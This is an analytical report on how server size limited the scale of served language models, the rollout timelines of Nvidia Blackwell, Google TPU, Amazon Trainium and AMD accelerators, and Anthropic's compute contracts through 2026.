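The threefold gain is also generous for that period. Zhao and colleagues reported that multi-token prediction made DeepSeek-V3 1.8 times as fast. With that gain and a target of 80 tokens a second, the pipeline can be only one H100 server long, which limits the model to 640 billion parameters at 4 bits. An H200 server with full memory would reach only 60 tokens a second. By November 2026 a threefold gain looked more realistic. *vExpert* (2026) describes tests on H100 servers in which the model accepted an average of 3.3 tokens per step. The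 gain in speed must be somewhat smaller than 3.3 times, because guessing and checking tokens also takes time.

The even split between weights and caches is a choice rather than a physical limit. An H200 server takes 30 ms to read its full memory, whatever the memory contains, so an operator could fill three quarters of it with weights and serve a model of 1.7 trillion parameters at the same speed. That would halve the room for KV caches, so the server could handle only half as many requests of a given length at once, and each token would cost about twice as much.

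With a single user the bound doesn't apply, because the GPUs need to read only the experts used for that user's tokens. In August 2026, LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* reported 271 tokens a second for one request on a server with eight H20s, using the H20 version that has as much memory as the H200. The model appears to have 1.6 trillion parameters, judging by the title of a SemiAnalysis benchmark report. LMSYS had spent years tuning SGLang, the serving software it develops, so the result is weak evidence of what operators could do in 2024.

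### What developers could have trained

A limit on serving matters only if developers would otherwise have built larger models. The same 2026 commentator uses the computing power available for training to estimate how large those models would have been.

The estimate for models released in 2024 assumes about 32,000 H100s running for three months at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, which gives roughly 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. The estimate also assumes a sparsity of 8, meaning eight total parameters for each active one, and that the best use of a training budget at that sparsity is about 120 tokens per active parameter. The number of operations is then 720 times the square of the number of active parameters, which gives 530 billion active parameters and 4.2 trillion in total.

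| Year of the model | Training operations | Best total size at a sparsity of 8 | Bound at 80 tokens/s and 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion (H100) |
| 2024 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 4.2 trillion | 1.1–1.3 trillion (H200, H100) |
| Early 2025 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 7.2 trillion | 1.1–1.3 trillion (H200, H100) |

On these figures, a model of the ideal size just about fit the available hardware in 2023, but was more than three times too large in 2024 and about six times too large in early 2025. The training budgets are guesses based on reports about clusters, and the ratio of 120 combines results from two papers on much smaller training runs. But the ideal size grows with the square root of the budget, so halving the 2024 budget would still give an ideal size of about 3 trillion parameters.

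Epoch AI has a different explanation for why leading models became smaller after GPT-4. After ChatGPT, serving became a large part of a model's cost to its developer. Developers could save money by training a smaller model on more text than the ideal ratio calls for, since smaller models are cheaper to serve. Epoch AI's example is Meta, which used far more compute to train Llama 3 70B than Llama 2 70B but kept the model the same size.

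Server size cannot explain that example, because a model of 70 billion parameters fits easily into eight H100s. For small and medium models, Epoch AI's account is clearly better. For the largest models, the two explanations are hard to separate, because server size affects prices as well as speed. A model that fills most of a server's memory leaves little room for caches, so fewer users share the cost of the hardware. The pressure to keep serving costs down would have favoured smaller models even on ideal hardware, but small servers greatly increased the extra cost of serving a large one.

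### The case of GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, before rack-scale systems were running in large numbers. Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) reported that it was the company's largest model so far, but that OpenAI declined to give its size or the computing power used to train it. Subscribers to the $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan got it first, and those on cheaper plans had to wait until the following week. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blamed the delay on a shortage of GPUs.

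OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens to use GPT-4.5 through its programming interface (API), according to its *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)*. SiliconANGLE (2025) calculated that these prices were 30 and 15 times those of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* quotes OpenAI's launch-day warning that it was "evaluating whether to continue serving it in the API long-term". OpenAI said this was because it needed to balance current services against building future models.

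Less than seven weeks later, on 14 April, OpenAI told developers that it would withdraw the model, and it did so on 14 July, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. It recommended GPT-4.1, at $2 per million input tokens, as the replacement. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14*, a user paraphrased Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, as explaining that the company needed the GPUs back.

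OpenAI has never published GPT-4.5's parameter count, so it is not known whether the model was too large for its servers. If it had the 7.2 trillion parameters that the commentator's model gives for early 2025, it would have needed seven H200 servers in sequence at 4 bits per weight. Each pass would have taken 120 ms, which allows about eight tokens a second, or 25 with a threefold gain from multi-token prediction. A service that slow, with each copy of the model occupying 56 GPUs, would have been expensive to run and would have competed with OpenAI's other models for hardware.

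The prices don't fit this explanation well. The speed of reading memory limits how fast a model can generate output tokens, while the cost of processing input depends mainly on arithmetic, and therefore on the number of active parameters. If memory had been the main problem, the output price should have risen more than the input price. Compared with GPT-4o, however, the input price rose twice as much as the output price. This suggests that GPT-4.5 had a very large number of active parameters and would have been expensive to run on any hardware of the time. Prices are only a rough guide to costs, though, and OpenAI may have set them to discourage heavy use.

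GPT-4.5's price was also hard to justify. Altman warned that the model "won't crush benchmarks" (Fortune, 2025). Willison cites a coding test on which it scored 45%, compared with 48% for DeepSeek-V3 and 60% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning. If small servers had been the only obstacle, OpenAI might have brought GPT-4.5 back to its API once it had more of the larger Blackwell systems, but it did not. GPT-4.5 shows that a very large model was hard to offer widely in early 2025, but it is weak evidence for the exact limit on model size.

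### DeepSeek-V3 across many servers

The pipeline calculation assumes that all of a layer's experts sit in the same scale-up system, but DeepSeek served DeepSeek-V3 with each layer's experts spread over dozens of servers connected by an ordinary data-centre network. The servers used H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links inside the server.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes a design in which the smallest unit for decoding has 40 servers with 320 GPUs, and each GPU holds one expert per layer. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), DeepSeek later used a smaller unit of 18 servers with 144 GPUs, and each GPU held two ordinary experts and one shared expert. A separate group of four servers processed the prompts.

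This design largely removes the delay from reading weights. Each DeepSeek-V3 expert has about 44 million parameters, so a GPU with one expert in each of the model's 58 expert layers reads about 2.6 GB. That takes an H800 less than 1 ms, while an H100 server with half its memory full of weights takes 10 ms to read them.

The network now sets the limit instead. Zhao and colleagues calculate it for a case in which each GPU handles 32 tokens at a time. Every token goes to nine experts, as about 7,000 numbers of one byte each, and the results come back as two bytes each. At 50 gigabytes a second, this takes

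(1 + 2) bytes × 32 × 9 × 7,000 ÷ 50 GB/s ≈ 121 microseconds.

The GPUs alternate between two such batches, computing one while the other's data crosses the network. Each layer therefore takes at least 242 microseconds, and all 61 layers take at least 14.8 milliseconds. That gives 67 tokens a second before any gain from multi-token prediction. Zhao and colleagues call this a theoretical upper limit and expect less in practice. By the same formula, the links of a 72-GPU Blackwell rack would cut the time for each exchange to one eighteenth.

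DeepSeek's actual service was well below the limit. During decoding, it averaged 14,800 output tokens a second per server, or 1,850 per GPU, according to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. If each GPU had 64 requests in progress, as two batches of 32 would imply, each user received about 29 tokens a second. With 128 requests per GPU, each user would have received about 14.

DeepSeek also paid for the design in other ways:

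- **The shape of the model.** To limit traffic during training, DeepSeek sorted the experts into groups by server and allowed each token to use experts on at most four servers.
- **Computing power.** During training, 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 moved data instead of doing arithmetic. For serving, DeepSeek passed this job to the network cards.
- **Spare copies.** Some experts are far more popular than others, and every GPU has to wait for the busiest one. In the 320-GPU design, 64 GPUs held extra copies of popular experts and the shared expert, and DeepSeek updated the choice of copies from time to time.
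- **Scale.** The design pays off only for an operator with enough users to keep more than a hundred GPUs busy with a single model.

Other operators could reproduce DeepSeek's approach with considerable engineering. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a version running on 12 servers with a total of 96 H100s, released in May 2025, about four months after DeepSeek's report. Its developers separated prompt processing from decoding, used DeepSeek's own communication software, and wrote code to overlap computing with networking and to move experts between GPUs. In their simulations, uneven loads wasted more computing time as the number of servers grew.

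Even so, in a test with nine decoding servers, each server produced 22,282 tokens a second, 5.2 times as many as when LMSYS split the model over pairs of servers in the conventional way. Most of the gain came from storing fewer weights on each GPU, which left room for more KV caches and allowed batches four times as large. LMSYS estimated the cost at $0.20 per million output tokens, about a fifth of what DeepSeek charged.

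Later results confirm that the method works on ordinary networks. The developers of vLLM, another open-source serving system, cite 2,200 tokens a second per H200 on a cluster with the same kind of network. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) describes a service on H20s that spread the experts over a smaller group of 16 GPUs, to respond quickly enough and to keep a single fault from stopping too many machines.

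The bound of about 1.3 trillion parameters is therefore not a fixed limit of Hopper hardware. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, spreading experts across servers was possible and efficient. The commentator acknowledges this exception but argues that the largest models probably could not work within the constraints DeepSeek accepted, and offers no calculation to support that view.

The formula from Zhao and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the time the network needs. Traffic grows with the number of layers and with the model's width, which is the number of values that represent each token. The training budgets of 2024 could have supported a model with 530 billion active parameters, 14 times as many as DeepSeek-V3. With the same number of layers, that model would have to be nearly four times as wide, since parameters grow with the square of the width. The network would then need about 56 ms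 for each pass, well over the budget of 37.5 ms. More layers would make it slower still. Multi-token prediction helps less here than in the pipeline calculation, because every guessed token also has to cross the network. The operator could send fewer tokens at a time, but each token would then cost more.

Small servers were less of a limit on models that grew by adding experts while keeping the same number of active parameters. A model with ten times as many experts as DeepSeek-V3, all of the same size, would have more than 6 trillion parameters. If each token still went to nine experts, the model would create no more traffic per token than DeepSeek-V3. Hopper servers could in principle have run such a model across enough GPUs, although balancing the load across so many experts would have been harder. Small servers therefore most severely limited models with hundreds of billions of active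 parameters, because neither a short pipeline nor DeepSeek's method could serve them quickly to many users.

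## Nvidia's Blackwell, March 2024 to early 2026

Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024 and sold it mainly in two forms: a server with eight B200 GPUs, which directly succeeded the H100 server, and a larger system, the GB200 NVL72 rack. Most B200s went into GB200 systems, according to Epoch AI. The pace of Blackwell's rollout therefore depended on a kind of machine that Nvidia's partners had never built in quantity.

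### The design flaw and the first sales

On Nvidia's earnings call in May 2024, Huang said Blackwell would start shipping in the second quarter, Quartz reported that August. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in January, so its second quarter ran from May to July. Nvidia reported shipping only samples in those months. In early August, the news site The Information reported that a design flaw would delay Blackwell by three months or more, according to Fortune (2024).

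Nvidia acknowledged a problem on 28 August, when its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, wrote that the company had changed the GPU's mask "to improve production yield" (The Next Platform, 2024). A mask is a plate with the pattern for one layer of a chip, which the foundry projects onto each wafer, and yield is the share of chips that work. Huang said the design had needed no functional changes. Fierce Sensors reported that he also said customers already had working samples, including some of the Grace Blackwell systems that go into racks. The flaw seems to have limited how many good chips Nvidia could make, but not how those chips performed. A new mask cannot repair finished wafers, so TSMC had to start new ones. A wafer spends months in the foundry, so even a small correction can cause a three-month delay.

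Kress now expected the production ramp to begin in Nvidia's fiscal fourth quarter, which ran from late October 2024 to 26 January 2025, with several billion dollars of revenue. Fortune mistook this for the last calendar quarter of 2024, which would have been just within the second half of the year, as Nvidia had earlier promised.

Blackwell brought in $11.0 billion that quarter, according to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), far more than Kress had forecast. Its ramp was the fastest in Nvidia's history until Vera Rubin's, according to AlphaSense's *NVIDIA Corp Earnings*. TechTarget dates Blackwell's release to early December 2024, almost nine months after its announcement and about two quarters later than Huang had promised in May.

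Nvidia does not report sales of B200 servers and GB200 racks separately, so its filings don't show when either was first sold. Networking revenue gives some indication of rack sales, because every GB200 NVL72 rack contains Nvidia switches. In the first Blackwell quarter, networking revenue fell 3% to $3.0 billion. In the next quarter it rose 64% to $5 billion, and sales of NVLink, the technology that connects the GPUs inside a rack, passed $1 billion. This would fit Nvidia selling few complete racks in the first of those quarters and many in the second, although other networking products also affected the totals.

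### Why a rack took longer than a server

For a data centre, the eight-GPU B200 server was a modest step up in power. It draws at most 14.3 kW, compared with 10.2 kW for an H200 server, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a paper from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. A rack of four H200 servers therefore needs about 41 kW, whereas an NVL72 rack needs 125 to 135 kW.

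Much of the difficulty came from connecting the 72 GPUs with copper. Copper cables cost less than optical ones and need no lasers to convert the signal, but at these speeds the signal fades within a metre or two. The GPUs therefore have to sit close together, which concentrates their heat in one rack. Fans can't practically remove that much heat, so pumps have to push coolant through metal plates on top of the chips.

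Liquid cooling adds plumbing to both the rack and the building. Couplings join each tray to the rack's pipes, and any of them can leak. Outside the rack, the operator needs pumps, heat exchangers and a water circuit to carry the heat away. Many data centres built for air-cooled servers had none of this equipment. Some also lacked the wiring to bring 130 kW to one rack, or floors strong enough for its weight, which Huang put at nearly two tons in Nvidia's *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). Their owners had to rebuild part of the hall or wait for a new one.

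The copper links also made the rack hard to test. Thousands of cables run between the compute trays and the switch trays. A damaged pin or loose connector may cause errors only when many GPUs exchange data at full speed, so the manufacturer has to assemble the whole rack, fill it with coolant and run it under load to find the fault. Huang said each rack has 1.2 million components. A fault in one cheap part can delay a rack priced at $2.6 million to $3.5 million, according to estimates collected by Epoch AI.

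Software also had to change. The rack's CPUs are Nvidia's own Grace chips, which use the Arm instruction set, while most H100 servers had Intel or AMD processors, so operators had to rebuild programs for the new CPUs. Developers had to adapt their serving software to spread a model over 72 GPUs and to recover when one failed. Performance was still improving quickly after the racks reached customers. Kress said in May 2025 that software changes had made Blackwell 1.5 times as fast in one month.

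Press reports in late 2024 and early 2025 described GB200 racks that overheated, leaked coolant or had faulty links between chips. Nvidia has never published failure rates for these racks, so it is hard to tell how much delay came from the faults and how much from buildings that were not ready.

Nvidia's profit margins suggest that Blackwell had a difficult start. The company's adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell from 75.0% to 73.5% in the first Blackwell quarter, and it forecast 71.0% for the next. Nvidia attributed the fall to 73.5% mainly to "more complex and higher cost systems". The margin had recovered to 73.6% by the quarter to October 2025, partly because manufacturing cycles had become shorter, according to Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

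### When racks shipped in volume

Volume shipments are best dated to the quarter from late January to late April 2025, 10 to 13 months after launch. Blackwell supplied nearly 70% of Nvidia's data-centre compute revenue in that quarter. On 28 May, Kress told analysts that the racks were complex to build but yields had improved significantly. She said the racks were now generally available and reaching customers at "strong rates".

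One of her figures cannot be right as worded. She said the major hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, were each deploying on average nearly 1,000 NVL72 racks, or 72,000 GPUs, a week. At that rate, four companies would deploy 3.7 million GPUs in one quarter, but by October, several months later, Nvidia had shipped only 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China.

Revenue also implies a much lower number. Blackwell brought in about $24 billion in the quarter to April. At Epoch AI's estimated prices, that is 570,000 to 720,000 GPUs, enough for 600 to 770 racks a week if every GPU had gone into a rack. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, left out the word "each" when it reported Kress's claim. In August, Nvidia's *NVDA Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) put total production at about 1,000 racks a week. That rate fits the company's revenue in the following quarter, so the May figure was probably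 a total for all the hyperscalers.

According to Kress, Microsoft had by then deployed tens of thousands of Blackwell GPUs, and OpenAI was one of its key customers. IFP reports that xAI had 30,000 in Colossus by June 2025. That is enough for about 400 racks. Either company's GPUs could have served a very large model, so the hardware for the first threshold was in place 14 or 15 months after launch. Neither statement shows which models ran on these GPUs.

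### GB300 and the benefit of an old rack

Nvidia launched the upgraded version, Blackwell Ultra, in March 2025, when GB200 racks had just begun to ship in volume. The new GPU, the B300, has 50% more HBM than the B200 and performs 50% more 4-bit operations per second. Its 8-bit speed in a rack is the same, so the two chips count as the same number of H100-equivalents.

The GB300 NVL72 has the same footprint and the same electrical and mechanical specifications as the GB200 rack. Customers could install it in halls they had already prepared, using the existing pipes and power supply. Server makers could reuse their tests and assembly methods from the GB200, and software written for 72 GPUs needed little change.

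This made the ramp much shorter. The large cloud companies began receiving samples in early May 2025, less than two months after launch, and Nvidia planned production shipments for the quarter ending in July. Manufacturers converted their factories in late July and early August and were soon producing about 1,000 racks a week again.

It is less clear how much Blackwell Ultra hardware Nvidia sold before the conversion. The company said in August that the platform had generated "tens of billions" of dollars in the quarter to July. Nvidia's total compute revenue that quarter was about $34 billion, and Epoch AI interprets the remark to mean that Blackwell Ultra made up perhaps half of Blackwell sales. That would be surprisingly high if most rack factories converted only at the end of July. Eight-GPU B300 servers may account for some of the sales, but Nvidia gave no breakdown.

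Nvidia reported in November that GB300 had overtaken GB200 in the quarter from late July to late October, accounting for about two thirds of Blackwell revenue. This was four to seven months after GB300's launch. GB200 and the other first Blackwell products had taken 10 to 13 months to overtake Hopper in revenue.

| Milestone | First Blackwell products | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | March 2024 | March 2025 |
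| Samples | May–July 2024 (2–4 months) | May 2025 (2 months) |
| First production shipments | About December 2024 (9 months) | By July 2025 (up to 4 months) |
| Volume | January–April 2025 (10–13 months) | August 2025 (5 months) |
| More revenue than the predecessor | January–April 2025 (10–13 months) | August–October 2025 (4–7 months) |

The H200 had also benefited from existing server designs. Both products started from systems that engineers had already spent a year or more getting to work, so their lags are a poor guide to how long a newly designed rack will take.

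### Most of the sales, few of the largest clusters

In January 2026, Epoch AI released its database of chip sales. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the B300 by then made up most of the AI computing capacity that Nvidia sold. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) instead said that the B300 made up most of Nvidia's AI revenue.

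Nvidia's figures for the quarter to October 2025 support both versions. Compute revenue was about $43 billion, including $2 billion from Hopper. Two thirds of the remaining $41 billion is about $27 billion, or 64% of the total. A GB300 GPU costs perhaps 10 to 20% more than a GB200 for the same 8-bit speed, so the B300's share of new capacity was slightly lower, about 60%.

In December 2025, however, IFP found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters, including all of the top seven, ran mainly on Hopper chips.

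Part of the explanation is that sales change long before the hardware in use does. But IFP also estimated that Hopper would supply only 35% of the combined computing capacity of Hopper and Blackwell chips installed worldwide at the end of 2025. By that estimate, Blackwell was already ahead in installed capacity while it was almost absent from the top of the list, so the lag between sales and use cannot be the whole explanation.

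The list covers only a small part of the world's hardware. Colossus was one of the largest clusters in June 2025, with 230,000 GPUs, but had only about 3% of the 8.1 million Hopper and Blackwell GPUs that IFP counted for the end of that year. Cloud companies can divide several hundred thousand Blackwell GPUs among many sites, each too small for the top 20. This is often no disadvantage for serving models, because each copy of a model needs only one rack or a few.

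Counting clusters by their main chip also leaves out Blackwell GPUs in clusters that mainly use another chip. Colossus had 30,000 Blackwell GPUs, which supplied more than a quarter of its computing power, but it counted as a Hopper site.

Installation delays and a lack of public information about new clusters probably account for much of the rest. Epoch AI's sales figures include chips that are not yet online. Nvidia shipped about a third of the Blackwell GPUs it had delivered by October 2025 in the preceding three months, and many would have been waiting for installation in December. Nobody can rank a new cluster until it is publicly known, which favours older sites.

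IFP's estimate of the installed stock is rough. IFP assumes 3.1 million Blackwell GPUs were installed at the end of 2025, but Nvidia had already shipped 3 million outside China two months earlier. That assumption may be too low, or it may be about right for GPUs that were actually running. IFP's total of 3.56 million H100s, H200s and H800s is also below Nvidia's figure of 4 million Hopper GPUs outside China. Raising the numbers for both generations would still leave Blackwell well ahead.

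### The mix since then

Blackwell's lead grew during 2026. In the quarter to April, Nvidia's data-centre revenue reached $75 billion, which the company credited to Blackwell. In the *NVDA Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress described demand for GB300 racks as especially strong among hyperscalers and the developers of the most advanced models. Each of these customers had apparently deployed hundreds of thousands of Blackwell GPUs.

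In posts collected on its *AI chips* page, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. When sales grow steadily at that rate, the total ever sold grows at about the same rate. If Nvidia's stock also grew that fast and Hopper sales had nearly stopped, Hopper's share would fall from 35% at the end of 2025 to about 14% a year later, even with every chip still in use. Any new H200 sales to China would raise that share slightly.

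By November 2026, Colossus 2 in Tennessee had also become the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia had named Colossus 2 among its customers' projects a year earlier, when nearly all the data-centre GPUs it sold were Blackwells, so Blackwell probably supplies most of the site's capacity. Epoch AI has not published a newer count to compare with IFP's 18 out of 20.

### How long Hopper stayed in frontier use

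Hopper chips remained useful to leading developers long after Blackwell went on sale. IFP found that developers had used recent chip generations to train frontier models, the most capable of their time, for about four years on average. If that pattern held, they would keep training such models on Hopper throughout 2026. In December 2025, 21 months after Blackwell's launch, IFP knew of no published model trained on it, and most of the latest frontier models had used Hopper.

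That last finding is weakened because developers often don't disclose their training hardware. Models also come out months after their training begins, so one trained on the first large batch of racks in spring 2025 might not have been released until late that year. IFP was also arguing against selling H200s to China, and a long useful life for Hopper strengthened its case.

Owners have a good economic reason to keep their older chips, though. IFP estimated that a new buyer gets about 70% as much 8-bit computing power per dollar from the H200 as from the B300, and roughly equal memory speed per dollar. An owner who has already paid for a Hopper cluster only has to cover electricity, staff and space, and has little reason to switch it off while computing power is scarce.

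Customers were still buying Hopper in 2025. In May, Kress called the transition to Blackwell "nearly complete", but sales of the H100 and H200 rose the following quarter, as Epoch AI points out. Nvidia said in November that its whole installed base was fully in use, including A100s it had shipped "six years ago". The A100 was only five and a half years old then, and Nvidia has an interest in persuading customers that its chips last. Still, the claim is consistent with cloud companies having sold out of capacity.

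Academic researchers were further behind. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts mentions of chips in research papers. The H100 and H200 had 9,823 mentions, more than twice as many as a year earlier, while the Blackwell family had 902. The A100 was still ahead with 15,327. These counts partly reflect how long papers take to write and publish, but they suggest that many researchers get a new generation of chips only after the large companies have moved to the next one.

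IFP expects future chips to be used for frontier training for less than four years, because Nvidia now releases a new chip generation roughly every year instead of every two or three.

### Blackwell's lags

Blackwell passed the threshold for new sales almost as soon as sales began. Its $11.0 billion in revenue in the quarter to January 2025 represented about 650,000 to 830,000 H100-equivalents. The rest of Nvidia's compute revenue represented roughly 570,000 to 710,000, based on Epoch AI's prices for Hopper chips and an allowance for the weaker H20. Blackwell therefore supplied about half of the new capacity, possibly somewhat more. It had clearly passed the threshold by the following quarter, when it made up nearly 70% of revenue.

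February or March 2025 is a reasonable estimate for when Nvidia had delivered the first gigawatt of Blackwell GPUs. A gigawatt of IT power corresponds to 480,000 GPUs, so Nvidia needed to deliver another 150,000 to 220,000 after January. This would take three to five weeks at the average rate for the next quarter, though deliveries were probably slower at the start of the quarter. Installation took additional time, and the GPUs were spread over many sites.

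To make up most of Nvidia's installed computing power, Blackwell had to exceed all of the company's older chips combined. The largest part of that older stock was the 4 million Hopper GPUs sold outside China, and the A100s and the versions for China added perhaps another million H100-equivalents. About 2 million Blackwell GPUs would match the total, or 1.6 million counting only the Hopper GPUs outside China. Quarterly revenue, checked against Huang's total of 3 million Blackwell GPUs by October, suggests that deliveries passed both levels between July and September 2025. IFP's estimate that Blackwell made up 65% of Hopper and Blackwell combined at the end of the year is consistent with that.

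| Threshold | Blackwell | Months from launch | Hopper, months from launch | Basis for Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First revenue shipment | About December 2024 | 9 | 4–7 | Nvidia for the quarter, TechTarget for the month |
| Racks in volume | January–April 2025 | 10–13 | – | Nvidia |
| One developer has enough for its largest model | By May–June 2025 | 14–15 at most | Unknown | Nvidia and IFP, for the hardware only |
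| 1 GW delivered, all sites | February–March 2025 | 11–12 | 18–23 | Rough estimate from revenue |
| Most new Nvidia capacity sold | November 2024–April 2025 | 8–13 | 7–10 | Nvidia's revenue, with Epoch AI's prices |
| Most of Nvidia's installed stock | July–September 2025 | 16–18 | 22–28 | Rough estimate from revenue, before installation |

Blackwell took longer than Hopper to reach its first customers, but it was quicker to reach a gigawatt and to make up half of the stock of Nvidia chips in service, mainly because the market had grown. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $15.0 billion in the fiscal year when Hopper first shipped and $115.2 billion in the year when Blackwell did. At that scale, two quarters of Blackwell deliveries were enough for a gigawatt, and less than a year of them made up more than half of the stock.

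## Accelerators from Google, Amazon and AMD, 2023 to 2026

Google and Amazon design accelerators mainly for their own data centres, while AMD, like Nvidia, sells to outside customers. This affects the order of events and how long the lag between announcement and deployment appears to be. Most dates below come from the companies.

| Chip | Launch | General availability or first shipments | Early large use |
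|---|---|---|---|
| Google Trillium | May 2024 | December 2024 (7 months) | Training Gemini 2.0, before general availability |
| Google Ironwood (TPU v7) | April 2025 | November 2025 (7 months) | Anthropic, under contract for 2026 |
| Google TPU 8t and 8i | April 2026 | Planned for later in 2026 | Not disclosed |
| Amazon Trainium2 | November 2023 | December 2024 (12 months) | Project Rainier, 2025 |
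| Amazon Trainium3 | December 2025 | December 2025 (0 months) | Not disclosed |
| AMD MI300X | December 2023 | At Microsoft Azure in May 2024 (5 months) | Serving Llama 3.1 405B at Meta, by October 2024 |
| AMD MI350 series | June 2025 | By the third quarter of 2025 (up to 3 months) | Most of AMD's GPU sales that quarter |
| AMD MI450 series, in the Helios rack | July 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 (up to 2 months) | First racks at five customers by November 2026 |

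### Why in-house chips follow a different order

A company that designs its own chip can use it before offering it to anyone else. By the time Google made Trillium generally available in December 2024, it had already trained Gemini 2.0 on the chips and connected more than 100,000 of them in a single network. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), which describes how Epoch AI estimates chip sales, notes that Amazon also used its own chips, running Rufus, the shopping chatbot on its website, on 80,000 first-generation Trainium chips in summer 2024.

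Google and Amazon also don't have to convince an outside buyer. A cloud company that buys from Nvidia or AMD first tests samples with its own software, power supply and cooling, and it may ask for changes. Google and Amazon need the same tests, but they can run them while they are designing the chip. They can also accept a weaker chip if it is cheap enough. SemiAnalysis estimated that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000, while an H100 sold for more than $20,000. Trainium2 has about two thirds of the H100's computing power, so Amazon pays roughly $6,000 for the computing power of one H100.

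Google and Amazon each design both their chips and their data centres. Google has used liquid cooling for TPUs since 2018, so its newer data centres already had the pipes and pumps that many buyers of Nvidia's NVL72 racks had to install. Amazon designed Trainium2 for air cooling, which suited its standard buildings.

The lag looks short partly because of when the company holds its launch event. Amazon launched Trainium3 in December 2025 and made it available at once, but it had named the chip a year earlier. Trainium3 took 12 months from that first mention to availability, the same as Trainium2. Availability also doesn't guarantee volume. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) dates the first Trainium3 shipments to December 2025, but in January 2026 You and colleagues still found it unclear whether Amazon was shipping the chip in volume.

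An outside developer benefits from these accelerators only if their owner gives it high enough priority. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which rents chips from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, warned investors that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs".

### Project Rainier and the number of Trainium2 chips

Project Rainier, a group of data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic, is the largest known use of Trainium2. The main campus is in New Carlisle, Indiana, and a second is near Canton, Mississippi. Using satellite images and Amazon's statements, You and colleagues estimated that the two campuses had 750,000 Trainium2 chips by June 2025, six months after the chip became generally available. They estimated that the total would reach about 1.3 million by January 2026, including a million at New Carlisle.

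They used this figure to estimate how many Trainium2 chips Amazon had altogether:

1. **More than 1.3 million.** Anthropic had used Trainium chips elsewhere before the two campuses opened. SemiAnalysis put its capacity in early 2025 at about 15% of what it had at the end of the year. The research firm Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million of its own AI chips in 2024, though many were older and much weaker models.
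2. **Probably less than 4 million.** Amazon's revenue from renting out Trainium2 rose 150% in the third quarter of 2025, soon after Rainier came online, so Rainier seemed to make up more than half of the rented chips. SemiAnalysis also thought that Anthropic used far more Trainium2 capacity than Amazon itself did. Morgan Stanley had estimated from TSMC's packaging capacity that Amazon would receive 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in 2025.
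3. **A central estimate of 2.5 million.** You and colleagues settled on a range of 2 to 3 million, with Rainier accounting for about half.

Amazon's own total was only 1.4 million chips. The estimate was weakest in extrapolating from Rainier to the whole stock, because the evidence showed only that Rainier had more than half of the chips. You et al. had also said that Morgan Stanley's figure looked too low, but it was closer to Amazon's total than theirs.

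The estimate for Rainier may also have been too high. If the two campuses had 1.3 million chips, only 100,000 were left for all of Amazon's other sites and customers, which is hard to reconcile with the capacity Anthropic had before Rainier. Amazon said in October 2025 that Rainier was running with nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips, fewer than the estimate for June. It expected Anthropic to be using more than a million by the end of the year. That million may have included chips at other sites, but You and colleagues took it as support for a million at New Carlisle alone.

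Assuming a rated power of 500 watts per chip and Epoch AI's usual multiplier of 1.74, a gigawatt of IT power supports about 1.15 million Trainium2 chips, and Amazon's total of 1.4 million would draw 1.2 GW. Trainium2 probably passed a gigawatt around the start of 2026, a little over two years after launch, although some of the chips that had "landed" may not have been running yet. Blackwell took 11 to 12 months to reach a gigawatt of deliveries. Designing chips in-house shortened the wait for one favoured customer but did not make Amazon's ramp faster than Nvidia's.

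### What Anthropic has ordered and what is running

In October 2025, six months after Ironwood's launch, Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of Google's TPUs and expected well over a gigawatt of capacity to come online in 2026. Neither company has published how many TPUs are running for Anthropic. If the full gigawatt is ready in December 2026, Ironwood will have taken 20 months from launch to reach an outside customer at that scale.

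Anthropic signed larger contracts in April 2026. It agreed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years for up to 5 GW of capacity, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. It also made a further agreement with Google and Broadcom, which it described as building on the TPU capacity announced the previous October. InterCapital puts that agreement at about 3.5 GW, for delivery from 2027 to 2031, while Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives 5 GW. The two figures may not cover the same agreements.

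| Supplier | What Anthropic has contracted | What is known to be running |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Trainium | Up to 5 GW over ten years | Part of the 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that had "landed" by February 2026 |
| Google, October 2025 | Up to 1 million TPUs, over 1 GW in 2026 | No published count |
| Google and Broadcom, April 2026 | 3.5 or 5 GW, from 2027 | Nothing due yet |
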